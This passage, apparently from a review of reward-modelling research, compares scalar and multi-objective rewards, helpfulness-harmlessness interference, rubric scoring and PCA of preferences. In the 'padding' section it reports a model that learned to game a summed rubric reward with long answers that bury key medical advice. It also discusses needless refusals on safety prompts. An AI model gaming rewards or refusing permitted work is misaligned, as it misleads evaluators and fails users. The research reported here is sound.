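| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference was. It scored almost the same as the best model trained on ratings, and both give each answer a single score. Predicting all five attributes and adding them up did slightly worse than predicting helpfulness alone, except on a category of harder chat questions, where it scored 85.5 against 84.2. Using ratings and comparisons together raised the score slightly, and Wang and colleagues then raised it to 94.1 by extrapolating the change in the model's weights. Both kinds of label are for overall quality,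 so these gains aren't evidence for splitting quality into parts.

The data also lacked most of the cases in which a single scalar reward might fail. Annotators could not mark a tie. Wang and colleagues then removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. If annotators found some pairs of answers incomparable, many of those pairs were probably removed.

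Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated both kinds of training on HelpSteer2 data with 40 smaller base models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best one of similar size raised RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%, whereas the lowest and highest scores in the table above differ by about 2.4%. They searched for the weights on the five attributes that best predicted held-out comparisons, so people's overall judgements still determined the trade-off. On the newer RewardBench 2, adding a cyclic term to the Bradley-Terry score also brought only a small gain.

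### Training one reward model on two objectives

Splitting might matter more when the objectives conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. For each combination of six base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and three random seeds, they trained one model on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both.

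They then measured how often the mixed model was right on test items that at least one of the two specialists got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This is a demanding standard, because the specialists often succeed on different items. If all three models guessed at random between two answers, the mixed model would score 50%.

The loss in helpfulness looks smaller when measured by ordinary accuracy. Adding the harmlessness data lowered average accuracy on the 17 helpfulness tests by about one point, from 51% for the helpfulness specialists to 50% for the mixed models. The harmlessness specialists scored 44%. Some losses on harmlessness were much larger. On a set of requests that a model should refuse, the harmlessness specialists were right 89% of the time, but the mixed models correctly handled only a third of the items that either specialist got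 right.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for a cause inside the models. They identified the neurons most active on each kind of data and found that nearly half were the same for both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness specialist into a mixed model shifted its judgements in one direction, while copying it from a harmlessness specialist shifted them in the opposite direction.

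These results show interference during training. A single score could have fitted both kinds of comparison, because the two kinds came from different conversations. Bai and colleagues found that larger models seem better at learning such a score.

### When one objective improves at another's expense

Interference can also appear in the last step of RLHF, even when every objective has its own accurate score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly, and tested nine ways of combining these objectives. Five combine rewards and four combine gradients. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, one method failed to learn and the other eight made the answers shorter and clearer but less accurate. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives, and only the plain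 weighted sum reduced accuracy.

Their explanation is that a small training step raises an objective if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on that objective. In symbols, the change in objective m is approximately

η · Cov(r_m, s)

where η is the size of the step, r_m is the reward for that objective, s is the combined score, and the covariance is over the answers that the model currently gives. Suppose the combined score is 0.4 × accuracy + 0.6 × brevity:

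| Solution | Accuracy | Brevity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If a model gives only the first two solutions, equally often, training makes it less accurate, because the wrong solution scores higher than the correct one. If it gives all three equally often, training makes it more accurate, because the correct solutions average 0.7 and the wrong one scores 0.6. The reward is the same in both cases, and it ranks the short, correct solution first. Whether the objectives interfere therefore depends on which solutions the model can already produce.

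Separate scores let a developer notice the problem and respond to it. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. On one mathematics test, COVER's final accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for a fixed weighted sum. COVER's accuracy still fell 10 points from its peak during training, while the weighted sum's fell 15. On an easier test where the objectives already improved together, COVER finished within two points of the weighted sum on every objective.

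### Do the prompts cause the conflict?

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that safety and helpfulness conflict because of the prompts used in training. A prompt that only tests safety encourages refusal, so the model gets no training in being safe and helpful at once. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers per prompt for a set of safety prompts. Over 30% of the answers received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more didn't help.

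That observation is weaker than it looks. Drawing more answers from the same model gives a more precise estimate of the proportions but shouldn't be expected to change them. The best answer in a larger sample could be better, but a different model might also have produced safe and helpful answers to the same prompts.

The stronger evidence comes from MORA, a method that changes the training data. It finds prompts that the model being trained answers unhelpfully and has a language model merge each with a different kind of request. For example, a request for a fatal dose of a painkiller might become a question about which medicines to lock away from children, and why. The model being trained then answers several rewritten versions. MORA keeps the version with the largest gap between its most helpful safe answer and its least helpful unsafe one, and uses those two answers as a pair for DPO.

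Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such examples and compared the result with other methods for training on both objectives:

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MO-ODPO, the safest of the other methods | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

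In another experiment, a model was trained first for helpfulness and then on 10,000 safety examples plus up to 5,000 rewritten ones. The helpfulness win rate rose steadily with the number of rewritten examples, reaching 73%, while over 97% of answers to harmful requests stayed harmless. The extra examples also made the dataset larger, so the new prompts may not account for the whole improvement.

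The results support using better prompts to avoid needless refusals, but they don't show that helpfulness and harmlessness never conflict. Huang and colleagues measured helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on a separate set of harmful ones. A model can do well on both sets by helping with the ordinary requests and refusing the harmful ones, so no judge has to decide how much safety to give up for more help. The judge who can't rank A against D has to make that decision for a single prompt, and rewriting other prompts doesn't settle it.

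### How adding up criteria rewards padding

Even good separate scores can produce a bad reward if developers combine them badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this with medical rubrics, changing how the criteria are combined but not their wording. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as the judge, then had a different model evaluate the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well an answer meets detailed criteria for its question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness uses doctor-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an urgent referral clearly.

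| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. After training, the model wrote answers four times as long and often buried the important advice. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

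To measure the incentive before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore earn a higher reward after losing its key advice and gaining an irrelevant term. With grouped criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the reward.

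When criteria are grouped, an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the earlier painkiller rubric is split into two groups. The first contains the usual dose, the daily limit and the avoidance of unsafe doses, with a total weight of 2.9. The second contains who should take less and what to do after a missed dose, with a total weight of 1.0. An answer that recommends an unsafe dose but meets every other criterion falls from 0.77 to 0.26. Answer A falls from 0.92 to 0.74 because it doesn't cover missed doses. But answer B, which is safe but incomplete, falls from 0.49 to zero, so the unsafe answer still beats it. Points from one group can still make up for failure in another, and answers that meet different parts of a group all score zero for it.

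The best grouped version, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite each group as a single description with a failure clause, which denies credit to answers with faults such as delaying urgent care. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier attributed similar failures to rubrics that omit important faults. The small effect of the clauses suggests that such omissions explain only part of the problem in medicine.

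The researchers tested other explanations. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1, and reweighting the criteria left it at 25.3. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it stopped the model from learning. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset instead raised appropriateness to 66.3.

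With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Combining the criteria differently recovered only part of the loss. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. All the judges were language models, but two from different families also preferred the untrained model when shown medical answers without any rubric.

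Every reward in this experiment was a single number per answer. The weighted sum failed because it was unsuited to the purpose, not because it was a single number. In medicine, having the judge read the whole list of criteria and give one score worked about as well as regrouping and rewriting the criteria, so splitting the judgement for the final score brought no clear advantage there.

### Treating criteria as evidence

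Developers can also treat criteria as questions in an exam, where some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, assume that each answer has one underlying quality z. The chance that it meets criterion j is

Φ(a_j · (z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with quality. A small network predicts both values from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the most likely value of z, given which criteria the answer met and a normal prior centred on zero.

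Suppose two criteria are worth equal points and both have a difficulty of zero, but their discriminations are 2 and 0.5. Summing points gives the same reward to an answer that meets only the first criterion and an answer that meets only the second. With a prior standard deviation of 1, Rubric Response Theory gives the first answer about 0.36 and the second about −0.36, because meeting the first criterion is stronger evidence of quality.

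Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this method than when trained on summed points. Two other models showed no similar gain, with differences of −0.2 and 0.1 points, and Yazdani and colleagues ran each kind of training only once. All three models gave shorter answers on every dataset with this method, which suggests less padding. But the study's main measure was the share of criteria met, and in the medical experiment with summed rubrics, that kind of measure rose while the answers got worse.

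Rubric Response Theory also changes what a criterion's weight means. A developer who assigns points decides how much a criterion matters. Rubric Response Theory instead weights a criterion by its discrimination, which measures how much a verdict reveals about the one quality that all the criteria are assumed to share. A rare but dangerous mistake could matter a great deal but reveal little about the rest of the answer. Assuming a single quality also conflicts with the case for splitting, since an answer such as D can be very safe but not very helpful. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

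Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep groups of criteria separate for longer in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*. They group criteria by shared ability, find the model's weakest ability, and give extra credit for improving it. Their method raised scores on science questions by up to 7.4 points over the starting model. Each answer still enters the update as one number, its advantage, so the gain again comes from easier learning.

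### How many dimensions do preferences have?

If people's preferences consist of several objectives, researchers might be able to find them in the data without naming them first. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with 550,000 comparisons in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They ran both answers in each pair through a reward model and recorded its internal state for each answer, a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. They then subtracted the rejected answer's list from the chosen one's and applied principal component analysis to the differences. This method finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.

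Each direction gives a score for any answer. Luo and colleagues kept the first 100 and used a few comparisons to set their weights for each criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. With a Gemma model and five comparisons per criterion, the weighted scores predicted 90.0% of choices, against 71.4% for an ordinary single score. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many scores to adjust for each criterion. The ordinary score, unlike the others, was not adjusted using the five comparisons.

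Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 directions. That number depends on the model's internal representation and on how well a few comparisons can set the weights. Like the order dimension of a ranking, it describes a representation and doesn't count the things a person cares about. Luo and colleagues also didn't check by hand what each direction represents.

A more basic problem is that a direction of variation is not an objective if it doesn't affect which answer people choose. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the answers differ in length by 10 units, in either direction, and in ten of those pairs one answer recommends a dangerous dose, which counts as a difference of 1. The variance is 100 for length and about 0.01 for danger, so principal component analysis puts length first, even if the judges don't care about length and always reject the dangerous answer.

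Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for linking the two, but it contains a sign error. They shift the differences so that they average zero, approximate the Bradley-Terry loss for small score gaps, and conclude that the best weights lie along a principal component. The approximation is

1 − σ(x) ≈ 1/2 − x/4

With the minus sign in place, the only solution to their equation sets every weight to zero. This makes sense, because shifting the average to zero removes any consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers. If that difference stays in and the features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight is proportional to

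(average difference) / (average squared difference + constant)

More variation in a feature then reduces its weight, unless the chosen answers consistently have more or less of it than the rejected ones. The first principal component predicted choices about as well as a trained score, with 73.5% accuracy on RewardBench compared with 73.3% for the Gemma model. This is probably because the internal states came from a reward model that had already learned to separate good answers from bad ones.

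Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, started from reasons instead of variation. They had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and score the options on each dimension. For moral dilemmas, the dimensions included privacy and social harmony, and for chatbot answers they included conciseness and depth. The researchers set the number of dimensions, so it isn't an estimate of how many dimensions people use.

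These dimensions covered only 15% of the variation among moral dilemmas, 15% among films, 17% among wines and 6% among chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues then asked about 900 people to make 20 choices each, half between actions in moral dilemmas and half between films. Scores built from the ten named dimensions predicted people's other choices better than scores built from ten random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. They also predicted better than ten principal components for dilemmas and about as well for films, although the principal components covered roughly twice as much variation.

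The named dimensions made each person's preferences easier to learn from a few choices, but the model still combined them into one utility per person, so it couldn't represent someone being unable to compare two options. A person's agreement with a description also doesn't prove that the dimension influences their choices. When Wojtowicz and colleagues let participants confirm or remove statements about their taste in films, they preferred the resulting profiles, but the profiles predicted their choices no better than before.
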